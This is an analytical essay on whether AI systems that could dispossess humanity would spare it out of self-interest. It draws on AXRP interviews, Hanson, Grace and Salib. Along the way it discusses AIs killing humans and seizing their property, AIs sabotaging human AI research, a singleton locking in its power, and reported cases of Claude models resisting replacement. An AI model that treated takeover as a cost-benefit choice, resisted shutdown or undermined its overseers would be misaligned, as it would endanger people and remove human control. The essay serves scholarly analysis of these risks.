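# Precedent, Trust and Reciprocity: Why AI Systems Might Honor Their Human Predecessors

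## The claim that AI should honor its predecessors for its own sake

Several writers on AI argue that systems strong enough to take everything humans own would have a selfish reason to leave humans alone. More capable systems would probably overtake them later, and an AI that had displaced humanity would then be in the position humans are in now, with property it could no longer defend and perhaps no work that anyone would pay for.

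In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi described a future in which humans no longer work and live on income from land and company shares. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In his example, three kinds of AI run the economy: weak A systems, middling B systems and strong C systems. If the AIs kill the humans and divide their property, the A systems have reason to worry that they will be next. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that the A systems still do useful work, so they would be safe if the AIs only targeted those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that the A systems will one day produce nothing too, though they will still hold their savings. They will then be at risk from the precedent they helped set, that AIs may kill those who produce nothing and take their property.

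Here, a generation is a set of agents that holds most of the power until more capable agents overtake it. Humanity counts as the first. A generation's predecessor is the one that held power before it, and its successor is the one that overtakes it. Obsolescence is the point at which an agent can no longer earn enough to support itself, though it may still own things. The stakes of obsolescence are high for humans, and Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues against treating the two risks in the title as separate issues.

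Honoring a predecessor means letting it live, leaving it enough property to live on, and keeping the agreements made with it. This mostly requires restraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* distinguishes the familiar rule, which tells people to treat others well, from a "silver rule" that only forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Honoring is close to the silver rule. It does not require present legal claims to grow without limit, so it can withstand the objection in *On Owning Galaxies*, which mocks the idea that shares in AI companies will soon buy moons and galaxies.

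Honoring humanity requires more than keeping the species alive. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity because doing so is in the AI's own interest. A hostile reply with the same title argues that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would give the AI the same benefits. An AI that followed this advice would preserve the species in captivity, but it would have killed or dispossessed nearly everyone.

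A successor can honor its predecessors largely by doing nothing to them. Carrying out their wishes is a much stronger demand because it would take effort, perhaps forever. The economist Robin Hanson explains why in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016). Hanson compares trying to shape the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect someone far downstream. A splash is lost in the current, and even a dam may hold only until the water runs over the top. People who want comfort for themselves or their descendants need resources and someone to look after them. People who dislike the whole structure of a robot society would need strong political institutions, detailed monitoring and possibly global regulation.

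### The shared premises

The arguments differ in many ways but have the same skeleton:

1. The AI will have more powerful successors that it does not control.
2. How those successors treat the AI depends on how the AI treats humans.
3. The AI cares how they treat it.
4. Honoring humans costs the AI less than it protects.

Premise 1 comes from a 1965 observation by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine could fall behind too, unless it improved itself at the same pace or kept control of whatever it built. On AXRP, Filan identified continuing AI progress as one of the assumptions behind Assadi's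 case. Assadi thought this assumption might not be strictly necessary, since AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but did not want to rest the argument on that.

Premise 3 can hold even if the AI doesn't fear death or feel wronged. Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips. If someone took its savings, it could buy fewer of them. The premise fails for an AI whose goals will all be complete before any successor arrives, and for one that would gladly hand everything over.

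A small calculation shows how the four premises fit together. Let *c* be what the AI gives up by honoring humans, *q* the chance that successors it does not control overtake it, and *V* the value it places today on what they could then take. Let *d* be the amount by which honoring humans lowers the chance that they take it. Honoring humans pays when

*c* < *q* × *d* × *V*.

Suppose humans own 1 unit of wealth, the AI owns 99, and the chance of the AI being overtaken is one half. Honoring humans is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of later dispossession by a little over 2 percentage points. If the AI also had to carry out human wishes, at a cost of 10 units, the reduction would have to be about 20 points. The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is over the size of this reduction, *d*, which expresses premise 2 as a number. Even if leaving humans alone costs little and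 successors are likely, the argument fails if *d* is close to zero.

### Four ways to support premise 2

The argument from precedent assumes the least about the successors, because it holds even if none of them resent what happened to the humans or ever think about them again. An expropriation takes a group's property without its consent, by force or by changing the law. When one succeeds in public, everyone who saw it has reason to expect that others will join the next attempt, and so has more reason to join it too. The precedent effect is the resulting rise in the chance of later expropriations. Katja Grace, developing a claim of Hanson's about law, reasons in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* that many members of a looting majority should therefore expect a real chance of being in the next minority to be looted.

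Reciprocity adds a motive, with successors examining the AI's record and punishing or rewarding it even though it never harmed them. A version of this idea appears in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity From a Malicious AI* (2021), which reports the views of researcher Alexey Turchin. Turchin describes parents caring for their children, who then care for children of their own, as a caring deal across generations, and he hopes for a similar deal among minds that have never met. Such a deal works only if successors have some reason to keep it up, and expecting history to repeat itself does not give them one.

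The argument from trust treats the AI's conduct as evidence about its character. Third parties who have no interest in humans, and no wish to retaliate on their behalf, must still decide whether to deal with the AI. How it treated someone who could not fight back is some evidence of how it may treat them. Miller and colleagues suggest to their imagined reader that sparing humanity would signal trustworthiness to prospective partners, including other AIs and aliens. Kanad Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), an updated version of the letter, advises the AI to improve the odds that others will respect its property, but makes exceptions, including one for an AI that is certain of its future hegemony.

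The last kind of support does not depend on observation. An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned its own position, even when another act would now benefit it more. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, for instance, a driver rescues a stranded traveler only after predicting that the traveler will pay once safe in town. An AI that did not yet know whether it would be the strong party or the weak one might likewise favor a policy of honoring predecessors. Cooperation is acausal when it rests on agents predicting or resembling one another rather than influencing one another. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* applies one such theory, timeless decision theory, to the Golden Rule. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation it embodies, so its choice also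 bears on what similar agents do.

Some of the four kinds of support can fail while others hold. If an AI took all human property in secret and left no trace, there would be no precedent for others to learn from, no record for successors to judge and no evidence for a trading partner. Only the updateless and acausal reasons would remain. If the AI instead took the property publicly, but everyone agreed that humans were a special case that could never recur, the precedent would lose most of its force. But a disapproving successor could still punish the AI, and a cautious partner could still refuse to deal with it.

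### Three notions from game theory

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim 0. Betrayal is the dominant strategy, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law is likely to put humans and AIs in this position, where each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though both would suffer heavy losses.

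Repeated play can change the result. Suppose δ is the chance that another round follows the present one, and each player cooperates until the other betrays and then betrays forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Betraying now is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least one half. Salib and Goldstein's remedy relies on repetition. AIs with rights to make contracts, hold property and sue could build up many small, mutually beneficial transactions with humans. But repetition protects only a player who can respond in a later round. Obsolete and defenseless humans cannot, and along a chain of generations the party that suffers the betrayal is never the one that later holds power over the betrayer. Somebody else has to make the betrayer worse off, and there is a candidate in each of the four supports for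 premise 2.

A focal point is a rule or boundary that agents settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic example, strangers must meet in New York without having agreed where. Many pick Grand Central Station at noon because they expect others to think of it, though the station has no other advantage as a meeting place. Assadi treats secure property in the same way. Each owner respects the boundary while expecting the rest to respect it. This requires the existing boundary to be the one everybody expects, but it doesn't require affection, shared values, trade or a balance of force between the owners. Assadi concedes that the argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another focal point, such as property for AIs alone.

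### Seneca and Hanson

Seneca gave the underlying advice almost two thousand years ago in his forty-seventh letter to Lucilius, *On Master and Slave*: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He argues partly that masters and slaves come from the same stock, and partly that fortunes reverse. Callistus, once a slave, rose so high that the man who had sold him stood in line at his door and could not get in. Hecuba, Croesus and Plato all fell into captivity.

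All of Seneca's examples show that the powerful may lose their power, which supports premise 1, but only the story of Callistus shows a master later suffering for how he treated a slave. Seneca gives no sign that the captors of Hecuba or Croesus knew or cared how their captives had treated slaves. If a master's kindness won't affect how he is treated after he loses power, the risk of losing it gives him no selfish reason to be kind. The appeal to common stock could still give him an unselfish reason, which doesn't depend on how he is treated later.

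Hanson applied a related idea to AI in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", which Assadi cites alongside his own proposal. Hanson had asked a class of undergraduates what sort of robots they wanted, and most preferred weak, short-lived ones of low status. He asked readers to imagine instead that they had to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for useful trading partners and laws that kept theft and violence in check, rather than a nation of stupid and sickly people. Once robots far surpass humans, he argued, the choice is more like deciding where to retire, because retirees have few skills to sell and depend mainly on the inhabitants respecting property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept peace with them by the same law that kept peace among the robots.

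The comparison shows what humans, as retirees, should look for, but not why the inhabitants would keep respecting the newcomers' savings. Hanson's answer is shared law. His later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that humans and robots use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible. Retirement also differs from immigration in that most workers expect to retire themselves. Hanson notes that people rarely kill their retirees and take their property, and he hopes for the same restraint from emulations, computer copies of human brains that would do most of the work. Emulations that had retired to a slower life would face the dangers of war and revolution alongside humans and would be their allies. Assadi is warier of the comparison with human retirees, because societies have special norms about the old that AIs may lack.

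### An indirect argument

None of this requires an AI to like humans, or to think that they matter more than other beings. Miller and colleagues address most of their letter to an AI that neither loves nor hates humanity and could use human atoms for something else. Such an AI has a reason for restraint because it wants to keep what it has. Whether it can depends on what other agents expect or conclude, which its treatment of humans affects. Another obsolete group in the same position would have the same claim to restraint.

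The argument also doesn't require humans to be useful, unlike other appeals to an AI's self-interest. Assadi points out that Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labor. Thompson (2025) models a greedy superintelligence that stops short of taking everything because humans can flee to its rivals or, where it has a monopoly over them, because it has a stake in what they produce. That stake shrinks as human output falls. Precedent, reciprocity, trust and updateless reasoning could all still give an AI reason to honor humans who produced nothing, but only if it thinks it might one day be in their place or need the confidence of those who are watching.

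## Whether AI systems would have successors to fear

Premise 1 is that more powerful successors will come and that the AI will not control them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in detail for the second part and uses it to cast doubt on the first. If a stronger AI would endanger the AI that built it, the weaker one has good reason not to build it. Salib's talk of an AI's fears and wants can be read as metaphor, since his argument requires only a system that plans toward a goal and so behaves as if it had them.

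### Why a stronger AI endangers a weaker one

Salib starts from the standard three-part argument that AI could destroy humanity. An AI of any capability can have any goal, good or bad. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost every goal, so capable AIs will tend to pursue them. And alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard. The argument applies whether the makers are humans or AIs.

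In his first example, an AI that maximizes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. The steel AI begins to take apart the computers the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys its creator, because it has to keep running to collect steel.

Giving the successor the same goal would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behavior in training, rewards the first AI only for paper clips it makes itself. A copy of the formula will reward the second AI only for its own clips, so the two will compete for metal, and the second is better at getting it. Salib expects self-referring goals like these to be common, because an AI would learn very little from a formula that rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip.

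The first AI could instead tie both systems to one shared score. Salib responds by pointing to goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that went along with reward during training and keeps pursuing it when it no longer leads to reward. In one experiment he describes, a system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. A paperclip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal into clip shapes. Its successor, scored by the same formula, might find casting clips more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would score higher, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal.

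The first AI also could not easily copy its real goal into its successor, because it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters. Salib notes that this obstacle is specific to current machine learning and might not apply to every possible AI. An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but copies with self-referring goals would still be rivals, and large groups often act against the aims of their members. Running the same system on faster hardware is the safest option he considers, though a large increase in speed might itself change the AI's priorities. He concludes that aligning a stronger AI is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for humans.

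### Three abilities and a predicted plateau

According to Salib, whether an AI would actually hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk of doing so, and align the improved system. He considers all six possible orders and gives each an initial rating for its danger to humans.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a stronger system | Low |
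| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it is able | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it is able | High |

Salib thinks the first row is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require the one before it. Recognizing the risk requires an AI to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Improving itself requires that knowledge and also skill at frontier research. Aligning the result requires finding one of the rare safe designs among the many capable ones. Humans follow the same pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology,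 and none had solved alignment when he wrote.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. Humans would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. He also lowers the high ratings, because if alignment were easy enough to solve before self-improvement, humans, who can already improve AI, should be close to solving it themselves.

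Each AI's reluctance might not be enough to prevent successors, since companies keep building stronger systems despite the risk, partly for fear of competitors. Salib suggests that AIs could coordinate better than companies, because they might show each other their code and there would be very few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. AIs would have a motive humans lack, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

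### How models now help build their successors

AI models have since become heavily involved in building new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

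Humans still chose the goals. Anthropic wrote that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about what to work on, and that no system could yet design its own successor. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause in AI development while preparing to go public.

This record fits the order Salib expected. GPT-4 could already explain why a stronger AI might endanger a weaker one, though it was not very good at machine learning research. Later models became good at much of that research while alignment remained unsolved. But progress has not plateaued, and models that can explain the danger help build their successors anyway. This is only weak evidence against Salib, who was predicting what AIs would do if the decision were theirs. Present models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, and if one refused to help, its developer could retrain it or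 use another model.

While humans control AI development, successors will arrive whether or not existing models want them. An AI that had displaced humanity would decide for itself whether to build them, and in that case Salib's argument counts against premise 1, because the more the AI had to fear from successors, the more reason it would have to prevent them. If several AIs shared power, each might build a stronger system for fear that a rival would do so first. Salib suggests that this situation may have two stable outcomes, one in which every AI builds and one in which none does. If AIs are as good at coordinating as he hopes, they could agree not to build and keep to that for a long time.

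### Passing on the same goals

An AI that could reliably align its successor would have much less to worry about. Salib grants that such an AI might be glad to be replaced by a system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. The successor would use whatever it took over as the AI would have wished.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that bears on how soon this might be possible. It had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they could close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale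 models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring rubric. Still, it weakens Salib's comparison between human and AI makers. Both may face the same obstacles, but AIs may overcome them sooner because many can work in parallel.

An AI that passed its goals to its successor would still have later successors to worry about. On AXRP, Assadi said he expected the first AIs to be easy to align with humans, but thought that later ones would drift away as people made and copied new kinds. An AI's values are not stored in a separate file that its makers can carry over unchanged, and an AI trying to fix the values of its descendants would face the same difficulty. If each handover had a 90% chance of preserving the goals, they would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten handovers. The 90% is an invented figure and may be too low, since a successor that shared the goals would also want to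 pass them on and would be better at it.

Assadi accepted that his proposal to give AIs property rights would not make humans safer if humans could keep AIs aligned forever. An AI that could likewise keep its successors aligned would not need protection from them. The dangerous case is one Salib describes, in which humans push AI directly to superhuman levels and the resulting system solves alignment before they do. That system could take everything humans own and still trust its successors, so premise 1 would give it no reason to hold back.

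### A singleton or a last generation

A singleton, which is a single agent or perfectly united group with more power than all others combined, could forbid anyone to build its replacement. Salib points out that the first AI able to improve itself will be alone for a time, and that a single AI can easily coordinate with itself. If it secured its power during that time, it could make the plateau permanent. It would then give up whatever a stronger version could have achieved, and if it ran as millions of copies, it would have to keep them united.

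Assadi argues that even a group of AIs that will always be the most capable, and so need never fear obsolescence, may have a reason not to rob humans. The group may still employ or trade with weaker AIs, which may strike or demand higher wages if it does. Filan considered a case in which the top AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. He objected that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the machines first. He added that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the top AIs would only have to build more of them. Neither was sure how easily a threatened AI could wreck its own hardware. In this argument, labor costs restrain the top AIs even though they have no successor to fear. A singleton whose own copies did all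 the work could ignore the threat of strikes or higher wages.

Filan suggested that progress might also end, because AIs could eventually reach the best performance that a given amount of matter allows. Assadi thought that was far off and doubted that it would end obsolescence. He said that much of the past century's productivity growth came from innovations such as better ways to manage large companies, and that the best kind of company will keep changing as social dynamics change. Even a change in fashion could displace a technically perfect AI. He recalled a craze for rubber bracelets shaped like animals and imagined it giving way to one for slap bracelets, which different AIs might be better at making.

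Assadi called this argument very speculative, and it doesn't establish everything premise 1 requires. An AI that had lost its job to a change in taste would still be as capable as physics allows. Unless the newcomers greatly outnumbered it, it could defend its savings far better than obsolete humans could defend theirs.

Anthropic's June essay describes a future, which the company considers unlikely, in which AI progress flattens because further scaling brings smaller returns or because chips and energy run short. An AI in such a stall could not be sure that progress would never resume, so it might still have successors to fear. A known end would matter more than a stall. If everyone knew in advance which generation was the last, that generation, and then earlier ones, might lose the incentive to honor their predecessors.

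The earlier calculation assumed that an AI had an even chance of being overtaken. Honoring humans was then worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of dispossession by about 2 percentage points. If the chance of being overtaken is 5%, the required reduction rises to about 20 points. At 1% it exceeds 100 points, so no precedent or reputation could lower the risk enough. The argument therefore fails for an AI that is confident enough, even if not certain, that it will have no successors.

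### Upgrades and what survives them

An AI might also avoid obsolescence by being upgraded instead of replaced. When this came up on AXRP, Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can record their training data, inspect their artificial neurons and design them with later changes in mind, while evolution did none of this for the brain. Assadi replied that a digital emulation of a human would share some of these advantages. He later added that humans need not be as cheap to upgrade as AIs, because with so much capital at stake, they would be shut out only if upgrading them were impossible or extremely inefficient.

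That answer may help humans keep up, but it gives the AI no reason to spare them. An AI that expects to stay ahead through upgrades has no successor to fear, whether or not humans could be upgraded too. Humans would also have to get their upgrades before anyone took the property meant to pay for them.

Salib's argument makes upgrading look less safe for the AI itself. If retraining would give it different goals, by its present standards it should refuse, just as it should refuse to build a separate system with those goals. Salib asks only whether the goals survive, setting aside the puzzle of whether a thing remains the same once its parts have changed. By that test, a new system in another building may count as a continuation of the AI, even though an upgraded system on the same machines may not.

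An AI need not value its own survival. If it wants as much bent metal as possible, no matter who bends it, it needs only some capable agent to keep bending metal. It would fear a successor with different goals but welcome one that shared its own. An AI that wants to bend the metal itself must survive to succeed, so it would have to fear even an identical successor. Salib thinks goals of this second kind are the likely default, because training rewards an AI for its own actions. His discussion of misgeneralization makes this less certain. If an AI rewarded for making paperclips can come to value bending metal instead, it might also come to value paperclips that others make.

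Current models' statements about being replaced are mixed. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. When the scenario left it no other option, its aversion to shutdown led to misaligned behavior. The research group Anima Labs has collected 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their retirement, and reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue. Writing for the group in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) adds that newer models are much less averse to retirement than older ones, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

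Training may be a simpler explanation, since Anthropic has said that part of its answer is to train models to view replacement more positively. What models say about retirement therefore partly reflects what developers want them to say, and is a poor guide to what a more independent AI would want. If the training works fully, premise 3 no longer holds, although an AI content to be replaced might also have less desire to seize power.

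### What happens to replaced models

Today's models are replaced quickly. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic released seven models in its Opus line in roughly fifteen months up to July 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after user protests made it reverse an earlier attempt to do so.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models with significant internal use. Anthropic said it would interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about later models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which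 Anthropic then developed. The blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* welcomed these steps as going beyond anything its author had seen at other AI laboratories.

Anthropic has since done more for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic did not promise the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as retired, so requests to them fail, and gave January 22, 2027 as the retirement date for Opus 4.5. Customers receive at least 60 days' notice before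 a model is retired. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Keeping a model's weights means someone could run it again. Whether this benefits the model is less clear and depends on its goals. *Model weight preservation* supports the policy more as a good precedent than as a direct help to the model. An AI that cared only about not being erased would get most of what it wanted from storage. A paperclip maximizer would get almost nothing, because it can't make paperclips in storage. It would need to keep running, or at least to have property that someone else used for its purposes. Anthropic has said it is exploring ways to give past models concrete means of pursuing their interests, but it has made no general commitment to do so.

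## Precedent: how taking from humans could endanger the takers

An AI that expects successors it cannot control still needs a reason to think that robbing humans would put its own property in greater danger. Hanson (1994) gave an early version of that reason in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay about emulations, then known as uploads. He asked what would stop them from defaulting on their loans and seizing everyone else's capital, and compared this to short people rising up one night and killing all the tall people. Short people could perhaps win if they acted together, but they have tall friends, and they know that "all the blond people might go next week" and can't tell where the killing would stop. Hanson therefore advised humans to let uploads live, work and trade among them, and noted that a similar argument applied to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

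### Why the first taking is the hardest

Hanson returned to the example in 2009 in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, noting that everyone outside a small group could always agree to kill or enslave its members. Reaching that agreement is hard, so the victims must own enough to make the effort worthwhile. Once a majority has managed it, doing the same to another small group is easier, and everyone has more to fear from further rounds. People who see this coming will count that fear among the drawbacks of the first round.

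The consequences are worse still when the victims are well integrated into society. They are likely to hear early of a plan to kill them, and they can resist, retaliate against the plotters, or propose a different victim. Killing them also hurts everyone who deals with them or cares about them. Humans who no longer worked would have lost some of these ties, but they could still be landlords, shareholders and lenders.

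Besides retirees, Hanson cited the idle rich as a group that societies could rob but don't. A commenter on the post objected that genocide has been common over the past two centuries. Hanson had already granted that violence is common between groups separated by territory, culture or class, so his argument is much weaker if AIs and humans live apart. Grace objected that people may spare the old out of sympathy or to look good, and AIs might lack both motives. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities is a better test of how well self-interest protects people. Grace thought these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but had not looked into it extensively.

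Grace also explained why the plotters would have trouble assembling a majority. On this account, law works because a very large group of agents have committed to siding with the victim whenever a smaller group attacks another. Plotters must win most of them over before anyone reports the plot, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. Even an agent with a risk-free place in the winning coalition has to consider the precedent effect, since it will belong to a smaller society that has just looted a minority and got away with it. Some agents can be confident of staying on the winning side in later rounds, but there may be too few of them to form a majority.

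In Assadi's example, the weak A systems are most at risk, because they will be the next to stop producing anything. On AXRP, Assadi compared the rule they would help set by taking from humans with the principle that whoever does not work shall not eat, which is bad for anyone who plans to retire. The A systems would be safer under a rule that lets owners keep their property whether or not they are useful. But they might regard humans as a special case, and a rule that applied only to humans would not threaten them.

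### How large the rise in risk must be

We can describe an AI system's choice with a small model. Let *g* be its gain from taking human property, minus the cost of taking it, and let *V* be the value of what it already owns. Let *p*₀ be the chance that others later take its property if it doesn't take human property, and *p*₁ the chance if it does. Let *w* be the weight it gives today to a future loss, which is 1 if it cares about the future as much as the present and less than 1 if it discounts the future.

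If the AI holds back, its expected loss is *w* × *p*₀ × *V*. If it takes part, it gains *g* but its expected loss becomes *w* × *p*₁ × *V*. It should hold back when

*w* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *g*.

The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the precedent effect for this one AI. It already includes the chance that stronger systems overtake the AI at all, which the calculation in the first section treated separately.

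Suppose the AI owns 20 units, would gain 2 by taking part, and gives future losses a weight of 0.8. It should hold back if taking part raises its own risk of being robbed later by more than 12.5 percentage points, for instance from 10% to above 22.5%. If it would gain 8 units, the rise must exceed 50 points. If the AI keeps what it takes, later robbers could take that too, so with a starting risk of 10% the thresholds fall to about 10.5 and 33 points.

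As in the earlier calculation, the result depends on how much taking from humans raises the AI's own risk. An AI that already has a 90% chance of losing everything has little reason to hold back, because its risk can rise by only 10 percentage points.

In the model, if the AIs divide human property in proportion to what each of them already owns, the ratio of *g* to *V* equals the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth. When humans own 1% of everything, a rise of about 1.3 points is enough to protect them. When they own more than about 44%, no rise is enough, because the AIs would gain more now than they would lose later, even if the later loss were certain. Precedent therefore protects humans best once AIs own nearly everything, and worst early on, when humans still own most things and AIs may already be able to take them. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property in any case, because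 they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them.

An AI with no legal standing has little to lose if the law collapses. If it also owns nothing, its *V* is zero, unless it counts its own continued operation, and precedent then gives it no reason to hold back. This is why Assadi wants to give AIs property.

### Who would join

The model can include Grace's point about majorities. Suppose the A, B and C systems each hold a third of all power, so that any two kinds could rob humans but no kind could alone. Each kind owns 20 units and would gain 2 by taking part, so the threshold is again 12.5 points. If the AIs leave humans alone, there is a 10% chance that someone later expropriates one of the three. Successfully robbing humans raises that chance, and the weakest systems are the most likely victims.

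| Kind of AI | Chance of being the victim, if there is one | Added risk if a later taking becomes 50% likely | Added risk if it becomes 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 60% | 24 points | 18 points |
| B (middling) | 35% | 14 points | 10.5 points |
| C (strong) | 5% | 2 points | 1.5 points |

If a later taking becomes 50% likely, the A and B systems both refuse, and the C systems, which favor the robbery either way, cannot act alone. If it becomes only 40% likely, the B systems join the C systems and humans lose their property. The figures are invented, but they show that the outcome can depend on a modest difference in how likely the AIs think one expropriation is to lead to another, and that the middling systems decide it.

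The table treats each kind of AI as a bloc that makes a single decision, but real AIs might decide separately. One AI among millions may expect the robbery to go ahead whatever it does. Joining would then bring it a share of the property and add nothing to the danger, so each AI would have reason to join even if all of them preferred that the robbery fail. Fear of precedent can then stop them only if something else deters each AI from joining, such as the punishment that Grace expects early plotters to face. That fear does give AIs a reason to support a system that punishes robbers.

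On AXRP, Filan raised a related worry about stability. Even if robbing humans is irrational for every AI, it might seem slightly rational to some, and each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi agreed that once expropriation had started, other AIs would have less reason to refrain, and found this somewhat concerning. In the model, the first successful robbery raises *p*₀ for everybody, so a further robbery adds less to it. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another, because a single robbery could undermine the whole system.

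### Lost investment and strikes

Assadi's strike argument suggests that a C system may lose money by robbing humans even if nobody ever robs it, because its employees and trading partners will change what they do long before anyone tries to rob them.

Owners who fear seizure may invest less. Suppose a workshop costs 100 units to build and earns 8 a year. To an owner who could earn 5% elsewhere, it is worth 160 if the property is secure. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone seizes it, it is worth only about 80, so the owner doesn't build it. Customers who would have bought from the workshop lose that option, however safe their own property is.

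Strikes or demands for higher pay would cost the C system more directly. An AI that saves half its pay and now sees an extra 20% chance of losing those savings has in effect taken a 10% pay cut, and would need a raise of about 11% to make up for it. If a C system spends 5 units a year on such labor, the raise costs it more than half a unit a year. That would cancel a gain of 2 units in under four years, unless the system can cheaply replace the workers with copies of itself.

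These costs are not a separate argument, because they would be small if the precedent effect were small. The workshop owner and the worker change their behavior only because they think they could be next. If everyone believed that only humans were in danger, investment and wages would stay the same. If everyone believed that all unproductive owners were in danger, working AIs would keep working but might stop saving for when they became obsolete.

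### The Alaska example

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take everything in Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids it, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and they could easily win the resulting war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't do it is that taking everything would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe.

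The sums involved make this believable. If the property were divided equally, each of the other Americans would get about $3,000. Someone with $100,000 in savings would lose on average if taking the property raised the chance of losing those savings by more than 3 percentage points. Someone with no savings would need to worry only about the wider economy.

Assadi called Alaska a hypothetical, not evidence. It could hardly be evidence, because law, sympathy, habit and fear all work against the plan, and nobody can tell from Alaska's safety how much fear contributes. Filan found two other differences. Alaskans would fight back, and other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, so they can easily imagine being next. Neither seems to hold when humans produce nothing and AIs are far smarter and do everything that matters.

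Assadi replied that weak groups often impose heavy costs on strong ones, as insurgencies show. Filan added that humans could do more damage as the AIs' possessions became more valuable, unless the AIs had also become much better at security. Neither wanted to rely on humans' ability to do damage. Assadi pointed to the A systems on the question of position. The Alaska example therefore applies to AIs only through the chain of obsolescence.

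### War Communism

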